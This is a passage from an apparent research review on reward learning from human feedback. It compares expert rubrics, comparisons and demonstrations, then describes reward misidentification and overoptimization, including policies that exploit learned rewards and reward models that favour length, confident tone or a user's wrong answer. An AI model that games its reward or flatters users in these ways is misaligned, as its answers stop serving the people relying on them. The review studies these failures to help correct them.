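| AlpacaEval, win rate | 42.2 | 39.5 | 46.4 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 26.9 | 28.2 | 28.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond, accuracy | 34.5 | 36.6 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.9 |

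Human-written rubrics beat the single rating on all nine measures in the study and beat model-written rubrics on seven. But the first two rows use rubrics from the same human-written collection to measure success, which favors the model trained on human rubrics. On AlpacaEval, where another model compares answers to everyday requests, the advantage over model-written rubrics disappears when the results are adjusted for length. On GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K, which have fixed answers, models trained with the two kinds of rubric scored within a point of each other.

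The difference is much larger when the model must tell two similar answers apart. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported a substantial gap between human-written and model-written rubrics. When Sun and colleagues had the 120-billion-parameter model write its own rubrics, it picked the preferred answer in 59.0% of pairs, compared with 83.1% using human rubrics. On safety questions, the figures were 48.8% and 92.5%.

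Sun and colleagues explain that models tend to list general virtues that both answers have, such as clarity and completeness, while people name the specific point on which the answers differ, such as a missing safety warning. *RubricRAG* (2026) likewise found that models capture some of the broad intent but miss the detailed, clinically grounded criteria that people write. For the warfarin question, a model might write a criterion requiring "accurate safety information", while the pharmacist would require the answer to mention bleeding risk specifically.

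Experts may also be better than models at predicting errors. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the criteria about errors to avoid from model-written rubrics left the score at 37.2%. They suspected that models had trouble guessing which mistakes a policy would make, and that predicting these mistakes takes human intuition and knowledge of the subject. A pharmacist who has heard patients say that "a couple of ibuprofen won't hurt" would know to include that error.

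Better methods for generating rubrics have only partly closed the gap with expert rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues' method drafts five rubrics, keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's, and then adds and removes criteria. The researchers used the final rubrics to rank answers from eight models and compared the ranking with one based on expert rubrics. Across four collections of tasks, the correlation averaged 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Two experts' rubrics might not produce identical rankings either, so it's unclear how much room for improvement remains.

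The rubrics worked as rewards despite that modest agreement. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on them improved its score on physicians' HealthBench criteria by 20.5%, and scored 4.5% higher than a model trained on rubrics from the best competing method. No model was trained on the physicians' own rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show what was lost by leaving the physicians out.

### ComplexConstraints and CoreCraft

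The strongest evidence that training on expert rubrics carries over to other tasks comes from Surge AI, another seller of expert data. For *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) had experts write 1,000 training prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria. Most were realistic requests for business writing, schedules and similar work, with many requirements that were unstated or depended on one another.

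Training Qwen3-4B on about 900 of these prompts, with the share of criteria met as the reward, raised that share from 57.9% to 73.4% on the remaining prompts. A Qwen3 model about 60 times larger met 73.9% without this training.

The trained model also improved on two tests that other organizations designed. Its score rose from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF, a test of following complicated instructions, and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge, which uses longer conversations. The largest gain was in remembering instructions from earlier in a conversation, from 23.6% to 45.7%, even though every training prompt was a single message. Mehta and colleagues suggest that tracking 19 requirements in one message exercises the same skill as tracking requirements that arrive over many messages, but they haven't tested this.

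CoreCraft applies the same approach to agents. It is a simulated company in which a model handles customer support by searching records and using other software. Experts wrote the criteria for each task. After training, the 355-billion-parameter model GLM 4.6 completed 36.8% of new CoreCraft tasks, up from 25.4%. It also improved on three outside tests of tool use. Its success rate on one of them, Toolathlon, rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. Toolathlon includes work very unlike customer support, such as grading coursework and synchronizing databases.

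These results show that a few hundred expert rubrics can teach skills that extend beyond the training tasks. The study can't establish whether expert rubrics were necessary, because it didn't train a comparison model on the same prompts with model-written rubrics, single ratings or preferences. The ComplexConstraints figures also come from one training run. Mehta and colleagues note that another team gained 6.7 points on AdvancedIF with model-written rubrics, less than their own 8.4, but the two teams started from different models and trained them differently.

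### What expert rubrics cost

At Surge AI, an expert writing a rubric first reads several models' answers and restates what the user wants and why. After drafting a criterion, the expert grades a reference answer by hand and checks that the verifier gives the same grade. The expert then edits the answer so that the verdict should change, and checks that it does. One criterion for a poem was to "avoid alliteration", but the verifier counted the phrase "his heart" as a violation, so the expert had to define the term more precisely. A second expert reviews the finished rubric, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements.

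HealthBench's 262 physicians each wrote about 185 criteria on average, covering 19 conversations. Tkachenko and colleagues call expert rubrics "painstaking to produce" and recommend having experts correct model-written drafts, which they say saves an enormous amount of time. But they give no hours or prices, and without such figures nobody can calculate whether an hour spent on rubrics conveys more intent than an hour spent on comparisons.

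Running the verifier also costs money. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt, and their medical rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, so checking every criterion separately would take 120 verdicts per prompt, or about 2.4 million for one pass through the training set. Smaller verifiers can reduce this cost. Xie and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model and used it as the verifier. The resulting policy scored higher than one trained with an 8-billion-parameter verifier that wrote out its verdicts and took 10.7 times as much computing time.

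Experts can save more time by writing one rubric for a whole task. Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard asked experts to grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. The explanations yielded four criteria, including whether the new query kept the user's meaning and the important names and numbers. A model applied these criteria throughout training on 79,000 questions. The trained model's search results were up to 6.7% better than those of a model trained on yes-or-no rewards, but the reward also included automatic measures of search quality, which may account for some of the gain. The approach suits a narrow task in which every output needs the same qualities. The pharmacist could reuse the criterion "says to ask the prescriber" for many questions, but would still have to write down which drug is dangerous in each case.

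## Experiments that compare the channels directly

The rubric studies rarely trained a second model on pairwise preferences from the same experts. Researchers in robotics and psychology have compared channels more directly, mostly in small games and simulations where they know the true reward and can check how much of it the learner recovers. Some experiments compare demonstrations with pairwise preferences, others compare demonstrations with words, and only a few compare preferences with anything like task decomposition.

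### One formula for every kind of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating every kind of feedback as a choice. The person picks one option, c*, from a set of options, and usually picks one that leads to high reward. A grounding function, ψ, translates each option into behavior, because a reward can score what a robot does but not a sentence or the press of a button. The probability of picking c* is

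P(c* | r) = exp(β · E[r(ψ(c*))]) / Σ exp(β · E[r(ψ(c))])

where the sum runs over every option c, and E takes the average reward if an option could stand for several behaviors. Kinds of feedback differ in their options and in what those options stand for.

| Feedback | Options | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | The two outputs shown | That output |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have demonstrated | That demonstration |
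| Instruction in words | Every instruction the person might have given | Any behavior that fits the instruction |
| Switching a robot off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | Stopping there, or carrying on |
| Reward written by an expert | Every reward the expert might have written | The behavior it produces in training |

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. The person chooses at random when β = 0 and almost never errs when β is large. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, in which an answer better by 1 point wins 73% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 would reduce this to 52%, and raising it to 3 would increase it to 95%.

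The learner applies the formula in reverse, starting with many candidate rewards and raising the probability of those that make the person's choice likely. Suppose a robot has to cross a room without stepping on a rug. If the person compares two paths that both end at the goal, the choice can show that the rug is bad, but it gives no evidence about the goal. A demonstration also gives evidence about the goal, because the person could have stopped short and didn't. However, the learner has to guess which options the person considered, and it may guess wrong. If the pharmacist never thought of mentioning a stomach-protecting drug, a learner that assumes they did will conclude that they rejected the idea.

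The formula also helps when an instruction could be read too literally. A robot that does nothing satisfies "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to do nothing would have said so. Similarly, a model that refuses to answer satisfies "recommend no other NSAID", but a learner that accounts for what else the pharmacist could have written would infer that the pharmacist didn't want a refusal.

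Jeon and colleagues used the formula to let a simulated robot ask for whichever kind of feedback would be most informative. Demonstrations were the best choice early on, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later for filling in details.

### When the person makes mistakes

That order can change with how reliable the person is. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated people who guided an agent across a grid where each of four tile colors had its own reward. When the simulated people were very reliable, the best demonstration query gave the learner more information than the best comparison. When they erred often, comparisons were more informative, even though β was the same for both types of query.

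This is surprising, since a demonstration picks one option out of a huge number and a comparison carries at most 1 bit. It happens because an unreliable person has many more ways to go wrong in a demonstration, most of them uninformative, and a well-chosen comparison leaves those options out.

A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose the pharmacist cares about exactly one of four things an answer might do, and the learner doesn't know which. The pharmacist could write any of 100 answers. Four of them each do one of the four things, and the other 96 do none. An answer earns 1 if it does what the pharmacist cares about and 0 otherwise. In a comparison, the learner shows the pharmacist two of the four useful answers.

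| Reliability | One demonstration | One comparison |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.01 bits | 0.08 bits |
| β = 3 | 0.24 bits | 0.36 bits |
| β = 5 | 1.12 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Never errs | 2 bits | 0.5 bits |

At β = 1, about 94% of the demonstrations would be answers that do none of the four things, so the learner would learn nothing from them. If the pharmacist never errs, a single demonstration identifies the right feature. The comparison does worse in that case because half the time neither answer does what the pharmacist cares about.

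Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise against always starting with demonstrations and finishing with comparisons. Neither channel divides the task into parts, so their result doesn't show how task decomposition compares with them. But their argument might also apply to decomposition, because an expert writing a criterion also chooses from a huge number of possible sentences, and could write many unhelpful ones when tired or careless.

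The learner also has to assume a value of β, and a wrong value can cause large errors. Suppose the pharmacist mistakenly picks an option that is 1 point worse than the best one. The formula then gives the true reward a likelihood of at most e^(−β), which is 0.37 if the learner assumes β = 1 but only 0.007 if it assumes β = 5. A learner that assumes the pharmacist is very reliable can almost rule out the pharmacist's real intent after one mistake. Assuming too low a value is safer. If the pharmacist never errs, the true reward is still among the best explanations of the data, but the learner is less certain of it than it could be.

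Developers often leave β at 1 for every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimated it by giving the simulated people a known reward to pursue and counting their mistakes. Estimating β helped even when their errors weren't random. In one test, the simulated people were shortsighted and too focused on the most intense moments. With β fixed at 1, the agent lost 37% of the possible improvement over random behavior. With an estimated β it lost 11%, and with a perfect model of the biases it lost 5%. But estimating β didn't help with simulated people who were too optimistic about what would happen next.

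The researchers also ran a study with seven people, who each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons on the same kind of grid. They deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by having the agent move six times a second and continue in its current direction if the person didn't press a key in time. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each color. Estimating β significantly improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations, and helped even more when the learner could choose between the two kinds of feedback. It made no significant difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

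The study shows the value of estimating how reliable people are. It can't show that people generally convey more by comparing than by demonstrating, because the researchers made demonstrating hard. The participants also read the reward off the screen, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted, which can be the hardest part for an expert.

### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared more channels, in larger environments. They simulated six kinds of feedback:

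- ratings of short clips from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two clips
- demonstrations by a trained expert policy
- corrections, in which the expert policy does better from the same starting point
- descriptions, which give a score to a group of similar situations and actions
- preferences between two such groups

The researchers used ten environments, including simulated walking robots, a robot arm and highway driving. For each kind of feedback, they generated 10,000 items, trained a reward model on them, and trained a policy on the reward model's scores.

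Most kinds of feedback worked well in some environments. Descriptions and preferences between groups generally gave the best policies, although demonstrations did best with a simulated swimmer. This result seems to favor decomposition, since a person giving a description states what is good about a kind of situation instead of judging a whole clip.

However, the descriptions contained an unusual amount of information. A program sorted all the recorded steps into 10,000 groups and labeled each group with the average of its true rewards. The reward model was therefore learning from the numbers it was supposed to predict for single steps, whereas a comparison only ranked two clips of up to 50 steps each. No person could supply such descriptions for a walking robot, because they would have to put an accurate number on thousands of combinations of joint angles and speeds.

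Preferences between groups also did well, although they gave only the order of two groups. This suggests that the advantage didn't come only from precise numbers, and that feedback about single steps spread across everything the robot did also helped. But the order still came from the true averages, so this result also depends on a judge who knows the reward of every kind of step.

Metz and colleagues then added noise to the rewards used to generate the feedback. This made comparisons wrong mainly when the two clips had similar rewards. Descriptions were affected least. As the noise grew, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward. Policies trained on descriptions performed much worse in only one environment, the swimmer, and sometimes improved, perhaps because a little noise kept the reward model from fitting small differences too closely.

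The researchers drew these errors at random from a bell curve and chose their typical size for each kind of feedback. A real expert might forget a whole category of situations, such as questions about gels. The simulation doesn't include errors of that kind, so it can't show how they would affect descriptions.

The result changed when there were fewer items: comparisons still worked relatively well, but ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. The researchers caution that they formed the groups using the full dataset and then discarded some, which may have put descriptions at a disadvantage. Still, a pharmacist will never supply 10,000 descriptions, so performance with few items may matter more.

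A reward model's agreement with the true reward was also a poor predictor of how well the policy would perform. In the Ant environment, reward models agreed closely with the true reward but produced mediocre policies. In Humanoid, a reward model trained on demonstrations agreed much less, but the policy came close to the expert's performance. A comparison of channels that evaluates only the reward models could therefore favor the channel that produces the worse policy.

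### Showing and telling

Psychologists have compared demonstration and language by having people teach each other. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) paired people for a game in which a learner steered a robot to collect objects. An object's value depended on its shape and color, and only the teacher could see the values. After each of ten rounds, some teachers sent chat messages and others replayed the round while the learner watched. Half of the teachers also saw the shapes and colors that the learner saw, and the other half saw only the values.

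| Average final score | Teacher saw shapes and colors | Teacher saw only values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played alone and saw only shapes and colors also averaged 59, so chat from teachers who couldn't see the shapes and colors gave learners almost no benefit. Those teachers had to write things like "top left corner is the best", which doesn't help in the next round because the objects have moved. Demonstrations worked equally well whether or not teachers could see the shapes and colors, because a teacher can collect valuable objects without knowing what the learner sees.

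When chat worked, it was more precise than demonstration. The most valuable objects were circles of one color, and only learners whose teachers could describe these objects weighted the combination of color and shape correctly. Learners who watched demonstrations formed the rougher idea that circles are good.

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this precision matters more as the rule gets harder. In the first experiment, 208 pairs played a similar game with rules at three levels of difficulty. The simplest rule depended on one feature, such as color. The harder ones combined features, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". Learners did better with language overall, and the advantage grew as the rule got harder. Those taught by demonstration tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. For example, someone who saw a teacher collect mostly triangles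 might decide that all triangles were good and nothing else was.

In the second experiment, with 284 pairs, hiding the shapes and colors from the teachers again made teaching through language much less effective and left teaching by demonstration almost unchanged. The researchers concluded that language works by naming features that both people know. Similarly, in the bit calculation, the pharmacist's sentence lost much of its value if the learner didn't understand its terms. A language model was trained on a great deal of text about NSAIDs, so in that respect it resembles the learner whose teacher could see the shapes and colors. A robot that senses only forces and joint angles may share far fewer concepts with the person teaching it.

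Demonstrations might have done better if the teachers had planned them differently. Three quarters of the teachers in the second experiment simply earned the highest score available, but people can do more than this when they set out to teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked some people to do a task on a grid and others to show how to do it. Those showing it visited a greater variety of safe tiles, spent more of their time on the tiles the learner was unsure about, and revisited tiles more often (1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10). A hospital's archive of past replies to patients may therefore teach a model less than the same number of replies that a pharmacist wrote as lessons.

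Simulations have produced similar results. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) trained pairs of neural networks as teacher and student. The teacher was given the value of each color and shape, and the student had to pick the best of three objects. Some teachers could send a message of up to ten symbols, whose meanings the two networks developed during training. Others could send two examples of good choices.

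Teaching with examples worked better than teaching with messages when there were three colors and three shapes, but worse when there were four or more of each. The researchers suggest this is because the number of possible examples grows much faster than the number of facts worth stating. Three colors and three shapes allow 84 different sets of three objects, and six of each allow 7,140, but a fact like "red is good" is equally easy to state in both cases.

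The researchers also reduced the teacher's training. When the teacher had seen only 5% of the possible assignments of values, students taught by message still did well above chance on new assignments, while students taught by example did no better than guessing. This tested whether the teacher could convey something new, which is a different problem from a trained model answering an unfamiliar question from a patient. There is also no obvious way to compare the human effort behind ten symbols and two examples, although the researchers found the same pattern when they varied both.

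### Instructions and descriptions

A person can tell a learner what to do now or what the person values. "Suggest paracetamol" is an instruction, and "avoiding bleeding matters more than stopping the pain quickly" is a description. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *How to talk so AI will learn*, using a mathematical model of a speaker and a learner. Instructions were better when the learner had little autonomy, and descriptions were better when it had to act independently. For example, the instruction to suggest paracetamol answers a question about a sore back but doesn't help with one about thrush gel, whereas the description might.

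Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues also ran an experiment with people. Their model predicted how people would speak, and a learner that reasoned about why a person chose particular words could recover what that person wanted.

In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) came close to comparing a bare choice with a stated reason. They gave people made-up preferences about flight features such as airline and price, and had them tell a partner which of three flights they wanted. The researchers then interpreted the same messages in different ways. Suppose someone asks for "the JetBlue flight", which is also expensive. If the message is taken only to identify a flight, the person may like JetBlue or expensive flights. If it is also taken to describe what the person cares about, a liking for JetBlue is the more likely reason.

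They tested each interpretation on 1,000 new sets of three flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

| How the learner read the messages | Best flight chosen |
|---|---|
| Only as identifying a flight | 52.8% |
| Only as describing preferences | 57.8% |
| As both | 59.1% |

Because the messages were identical, so was the effort people put into them, which is rare in this literature. However, the bare choice was at a disadvantage because the learner had to infer the chosen flight from the message, and its underlying language model did this correctly only 74% of the time. Having people click on the flight they wanted would have removed that source of error.

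The choices also became more useful over time. People kept mentioning the same few strong preferences, while each flight they chose gave some evidence about every feature, including ones they never mentioned. The descriptions were most useful when the learner had heard only one or two messages. For the pharmacist, this would favor stating the main criteria first and then using choices to settle how to weigh them against each other. But the new flights only recombined familiar features, so the test was much easier than a question about a form of medicine that training had left out.

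### Equal hours from the same experts

None of these studies gave the same experts the same number of hours in each channel, trained a model on each set of input, and tested the models out of distribution. Ghosal and colleagues counted pieces of feedback and acknowledged ignoring time and mental effort. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths let chat teachers write for as long as they liked, while each demonstration lasted eight seconds. Metz and colleagues used equal numbers of items, which may take different amounts of time. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per pair, so 10,000 comparisons at that rate would take 8 to 14 hours. Nobody has measured how long a person would need to score 10,000 groups of robot movements.

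Accounting for the expert's time could easily reverse a result. In the calculation for β = 5, a demonstration conveyed 1.12 bits and a comparison 0.47. If the pharmacist needs five minutes to write an answer and one minute to compare two, comparisons convey about twice as much per minute. Jeon and colleagues noted that a learner could take such differences in time into account when choosing what to ask for, but someone has to measure them first.

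The studies also provide little evidence about unfamiliar situations. Metz and colleagues trained and tested their policies in the same environments, and they warn that their learned rewards are well defined only for behavior like that in the data.

The fair test described in the first section would need a few more precautions to fill this gap. If the same pharmacists use both channels, half should start with comparisons and half with decomposition, so that criteria they discover in the first task don't always help the same channel. The researchers should train models after one, five and twenty hours, since comparisons may work better than decomposition when there is little feedback but worse later. Other pharmacists should write the test questions without seeing the criteria.

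## How rewards learned from preferences misgeneralize

Even if patients keep asking the same questions, a reward model can end up scoring unfamiliar answers, because the policy's answers change during training. The pharmacist compared answers from earlier versions of the policy. The policy then learns to write whatever the reward model scores highly, which may be unlike anything the pharmacist saw.

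### Why an accurate reward model can fail

One reason is reward confusion, as in the glass of water example. In a similar example from Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues' *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), someone who wants a large box always chooses a large red one over a small blue one, so the reward model may learn to favor red boxes instead of large ones.

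The misleading feature doesn't have to match the true cause this closely. Suppose the pharmacist's reward model gives an answer up to 10 points for accuracy, plus 0.1 points for each reassuring phrase. If the compared answers contain at most three such phrases, the phrases change a score by at most 0.3 points and rarely change which answer scores higher. The reward model would predict nearly all of the pharmacist's choices. But a policy could earn 15 points by writing 150 reassuring phrases and nothing accurate.

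### Three robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They call it reward misidentification when a learned reward predicts held-out judgments well but produces bad behavior when a policy optimizes it. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was right and the policy learned the wrong goal.

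The researchers used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In the second task, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon, and in the third, a robot scratches an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, the researchers took a policy trained on the true reward, replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, and recorded 324 attempts. A program compared every pair of attempts using the true reward, which gave 52,326 error-free preferences. The researchers trained a small neural network on these preferences, tested it on 1,770 pairs from new attempts, and trained a policy on the network's scores.

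| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success after training on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success after training on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned reward of the policy trained on it | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward of the policy trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

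In every task, the reward model scored the worse policy higher, so the reinforcement learning had worked and the reward was wrong.

In the recorded feeding attempts, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. Suppose it starts 30 cm in front of the mouth, at position +30. Until it reaches the mouth, at 0, its distance from the mouth and its position number both fall. If it continues to 20 cm behind the mouth, the distance rises again, but the position number keeps falling, to −20. The reward model had learned to reward a lower position number instead of a shorter distance, so it scored a spoon behind the patient's head above one that was feeding the patient.

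The Reacher failure resembles the one with the reassuring phrases. Fast movement correlated slightly with high reward in the recorded attempts, and the reward model gave it a small positive weight. The trained robot folded its arm and spun much faster than anything in the data. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it scored a spinning folded arm above both. In the itch-scratching task, the robot moved the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

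### Irrelevant features, noise and hidden causes

The Reacher reward model received 13 numbers, of which only 5 affected the true reward: three for the gap between the arm's tip and the target, and two for the forces at the joints. Tien and colleagues found that the robot performed far better when they removed the other 8, which included the arm's speed, and that it did worse the more of them they left in.

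An expert could have said in one sentence that only the distance to the target and the force matter. Choosing 5 of the 13 inputs takes about 10.3 bits of information, yet the reward model hadn't learned which to use from 52,326 perfect comparisons. The researchers knew the true reward and chose which inputs to delete, so they didn't test whether a real expert would name the right ones. Deleting irrelevant inputs didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, does matter, and an expert would have had to explain how.

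Mistakes in the preferences led to worse policies, often without reducing the reward model's test accuracy. In one version, a simulated person chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula and got about 3% of pairs wrong. The reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the resulting policy was much worse. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behavior than others with 98.5%.

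Another feeding experiment left the food out of the reward model's input, although the preferences still depended on it. Success fell from 97% to 4% because the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so the missing information mattered only for learning the reward. Something similar could happen if the pharmacist judged answers with the patient's medical record open while the reward model received only the conversation.

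In the itch-scratching task, neither more data, a larger network, nor removing irrelevant features was enough. Performance improved drastically only with an added input indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch. A later section covers methods that add such concepts.

### Length, confidence and agreement in language models

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reproduces this misgeneralization in a text task, where a model has to pick the odd one out of five foods. In one training set, four of the foods were always fruits, so "pick the one that isn't a fruit" worked every time. Reward models trained on this set often did no better than guessing on other kinds of food.

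Widely used reward models also depend on features that merely accompany good answers. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five reward models that give each answer a single score. All five scored between 89% and 95% on RewardBench, a standard test of picking the better answer. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, they scored between 45% and 54%, about the same as guessing. One model with 70 billion parameters was right 92% of the time when style favored the right answer and 45% when it favored the wrong one.

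These five models date from before 2026, but newer ones have related faults. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one, DeBERTa. To check for length bias, they paired wrong answers to grade-school math problems with right answers of about 170 or 480 words. DeBERTa did no better than chance with the shorter right answers, but usually picked the right answer when it was the longer version. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen the training data to remove this bias, had the opposite one and sometimes picked a concise wrong answer over a long right one.

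All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding that phrase to right answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. This matters for the pharmacist, who may want the model's answers to express uncertainty when it can't reliably determine whether two drugs interact.

The researchers then had the user suggest a wrong answer to questions that the reward models otherwise got right. The reward models favored the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. A policy trained on such scores could give a worse answer to a patient who writes "it's fine if I take it with food, isn't it?"

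Other biases are easy to miss. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph count among the features that can distort a reward model's scores. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that came to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

### What heavy optimization does

Reward overoptimization occurs when further training raises the reward model's score while the true quality of the answers stops improving or falls. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2023, using a large reward model in place of human judges. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) explains that true reward at first rose with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the original model, then stalled or declined. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*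 (2026) finds the same pattern across training methods and model sizes.

Aouad and colleagues asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward is at most about

σ√(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

where σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The formula resembles picking the best of n random draws from a bell curve, where the expected winner improves only with √(2 log n). M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. Once K exceeds log(pM), moving the policy further can't raise this limit and may start to exploit the reward model's errors.

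They tested the relationship by having a 70-billion-parameter reward model label M pairs of answers, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, then training smaller reward models on the labels. Each small model picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to a prompt. The highest true reward it reached followed √log M closely, even when random errors changed a third of the labels, though log M fit almost as well. If the gain is proportional to √log M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only 40%. The experiment did not use human preferences or trained policies, and the theory assumes that judging one answer reveals nothing about the quality of others.

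In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. For each prompt, a smaller model chose between two fresh stories from the policy, and DPO trained the policy on these choices. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes rated the results. In one run, the policy's Elo rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that a policy had reached with a judge not trained to judge stories.

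A judge's accuracy on fixed pairs was again a poor predictor of the quality of the policy it trained. Judges that reasoned before choosing were more accurate than judges that answered immediately, but produced worse policies in seven of eight settings. One judge also produced a better policy when partly trained, at 79.2% accuracy, than later in its training, at 82.3%. These rankings depend on the 32-billion-parameter rater, which also answered without reasoning and may have favored policies trained by similar judges. When another model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from the immediate-answer judges' policies only 42 times. Policies could also receive high ratings despite an obvious fault. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage began with the same line.

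### Choosing better pairs

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind has mixed results. When Tien and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326, the success rate in feeding rose from 6% to 60%, but it rose only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in itch scratching. The additional feeding attempts came from the same process as the original ones, so they were unlikely to include many with the spoon behind the person's head. In a running task, where the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, more data was enough to correct the learned reward's ranking of policies.

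Adding new kinds of examples can help more than adding more of the same kind. In the odd-one-out task, adding unlabeled examples from the other kinds of food was enough for the reward model to learn the right rule. Similarly, the pharmacist might give the developers real questions about gels without judging any answers to them. But the odd-one-out task was synthetic and very simple.

Chen and colleagues tested active querying, in which the learner chooses the comparisons, on six small grid worlds, including the ones with the rippling water. Two standard methods, which choose the most informative pairs, were often statistically indistinguishable from ordinary preference learning. The researchers' own method sorts whole attempts from best to worst, at each step choosing the attempt whose rank would be most informative. It raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 in one task and from 12.9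 to 18.1 in another, but made little difference in two of the six. The evidence is weak because there were only five runs per task, and the researchers warn that the method may be sensitive to mistaken preferences. It also selects from existing attempts, so it can't be used to collect preferences about a situation that none of them contains.

Counterfactual pairs are designed to separate features that should affect the reward from features that should not. In Srivastava, Singh and colleagues' *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), a language model lists the qualities that should matter, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Its training data also includes pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question and labeled "tie". For example, two answers about warfarin are equally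 useless to someone asking for a train timetable, so the longer or more polished one should not score higher.

The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, and accuracy on its safety questions by up to 13.2%. The reward models were also better at picking the best of many answers, which is a mild form of optimization. The method doesn't require anyone to list the misleading features in advance, but it relies on a language model to name the qualities that matter, which makes it partly a form of task decomposition.

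### Fresh comparisons

Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's outputs helped Christiano and colleagues prevent endless rallies in Pong, but this doesn't always work. Tien and colleagues tried a similar procedure in a preliminary exploration. They sampled 10 attempts from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old attempts, updated the reward model and policy, and repeated this 50 times. The reward model still had very low test error, but the policy still performed poorly.

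New outputs add no new information about the intent if a fixed reward model scores them. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, new pairs arrived throughout training but the same reward model scored them all, and the performance of some policies still declined after peaking.

Another option is to keep the policy close to the situations that people have judged. Tien and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward when the robot's behavior differed from the training data, as estimated by another neural network. Performance got even worse, because the robot could also exploit errors in the penalty. For the story-writing policies, the KL penalty limited real improvement. Reducing its strength from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the policy's highest rating from about 378 to 1,122, though only within a short period of training.

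### Larger reward models

Raychev and colleagues found the clearest gains from using larger judges. Doubling the judge's size was associated with a policy rating 136 Elo points higher for judges that answered immediately, and 116 points higher for judges that reasoned first. A 4-billion-parameter policy continued to benefit from judges larger than itself, but the 14-billion-parameter reasoning judge did slightly worse than the 8-billion-parameter one.

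In Fein and colleagues' tests, larger size also reduced a reward model's bias toward the user's wrong answer. Of two models trained the same way, the one with 0.6 billion parameters favored the wrong answer 43% of the time, and the one with 8 billion did so 24% of the time. Another model with 8 billion parameters did so 58% of the time, so training matters too.

The robot tasks show that a larger reward model may not help, because it can fit its training data better without learning what matters outside that data. Only performance on the feeding task, which had the largest dataset, improved steadily as the reward model grew. In one comparison, a larger network's reward was closer to the true reward in situations from the training data but further from it in situations the trained policy reached.

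### Removing known biases one at a time

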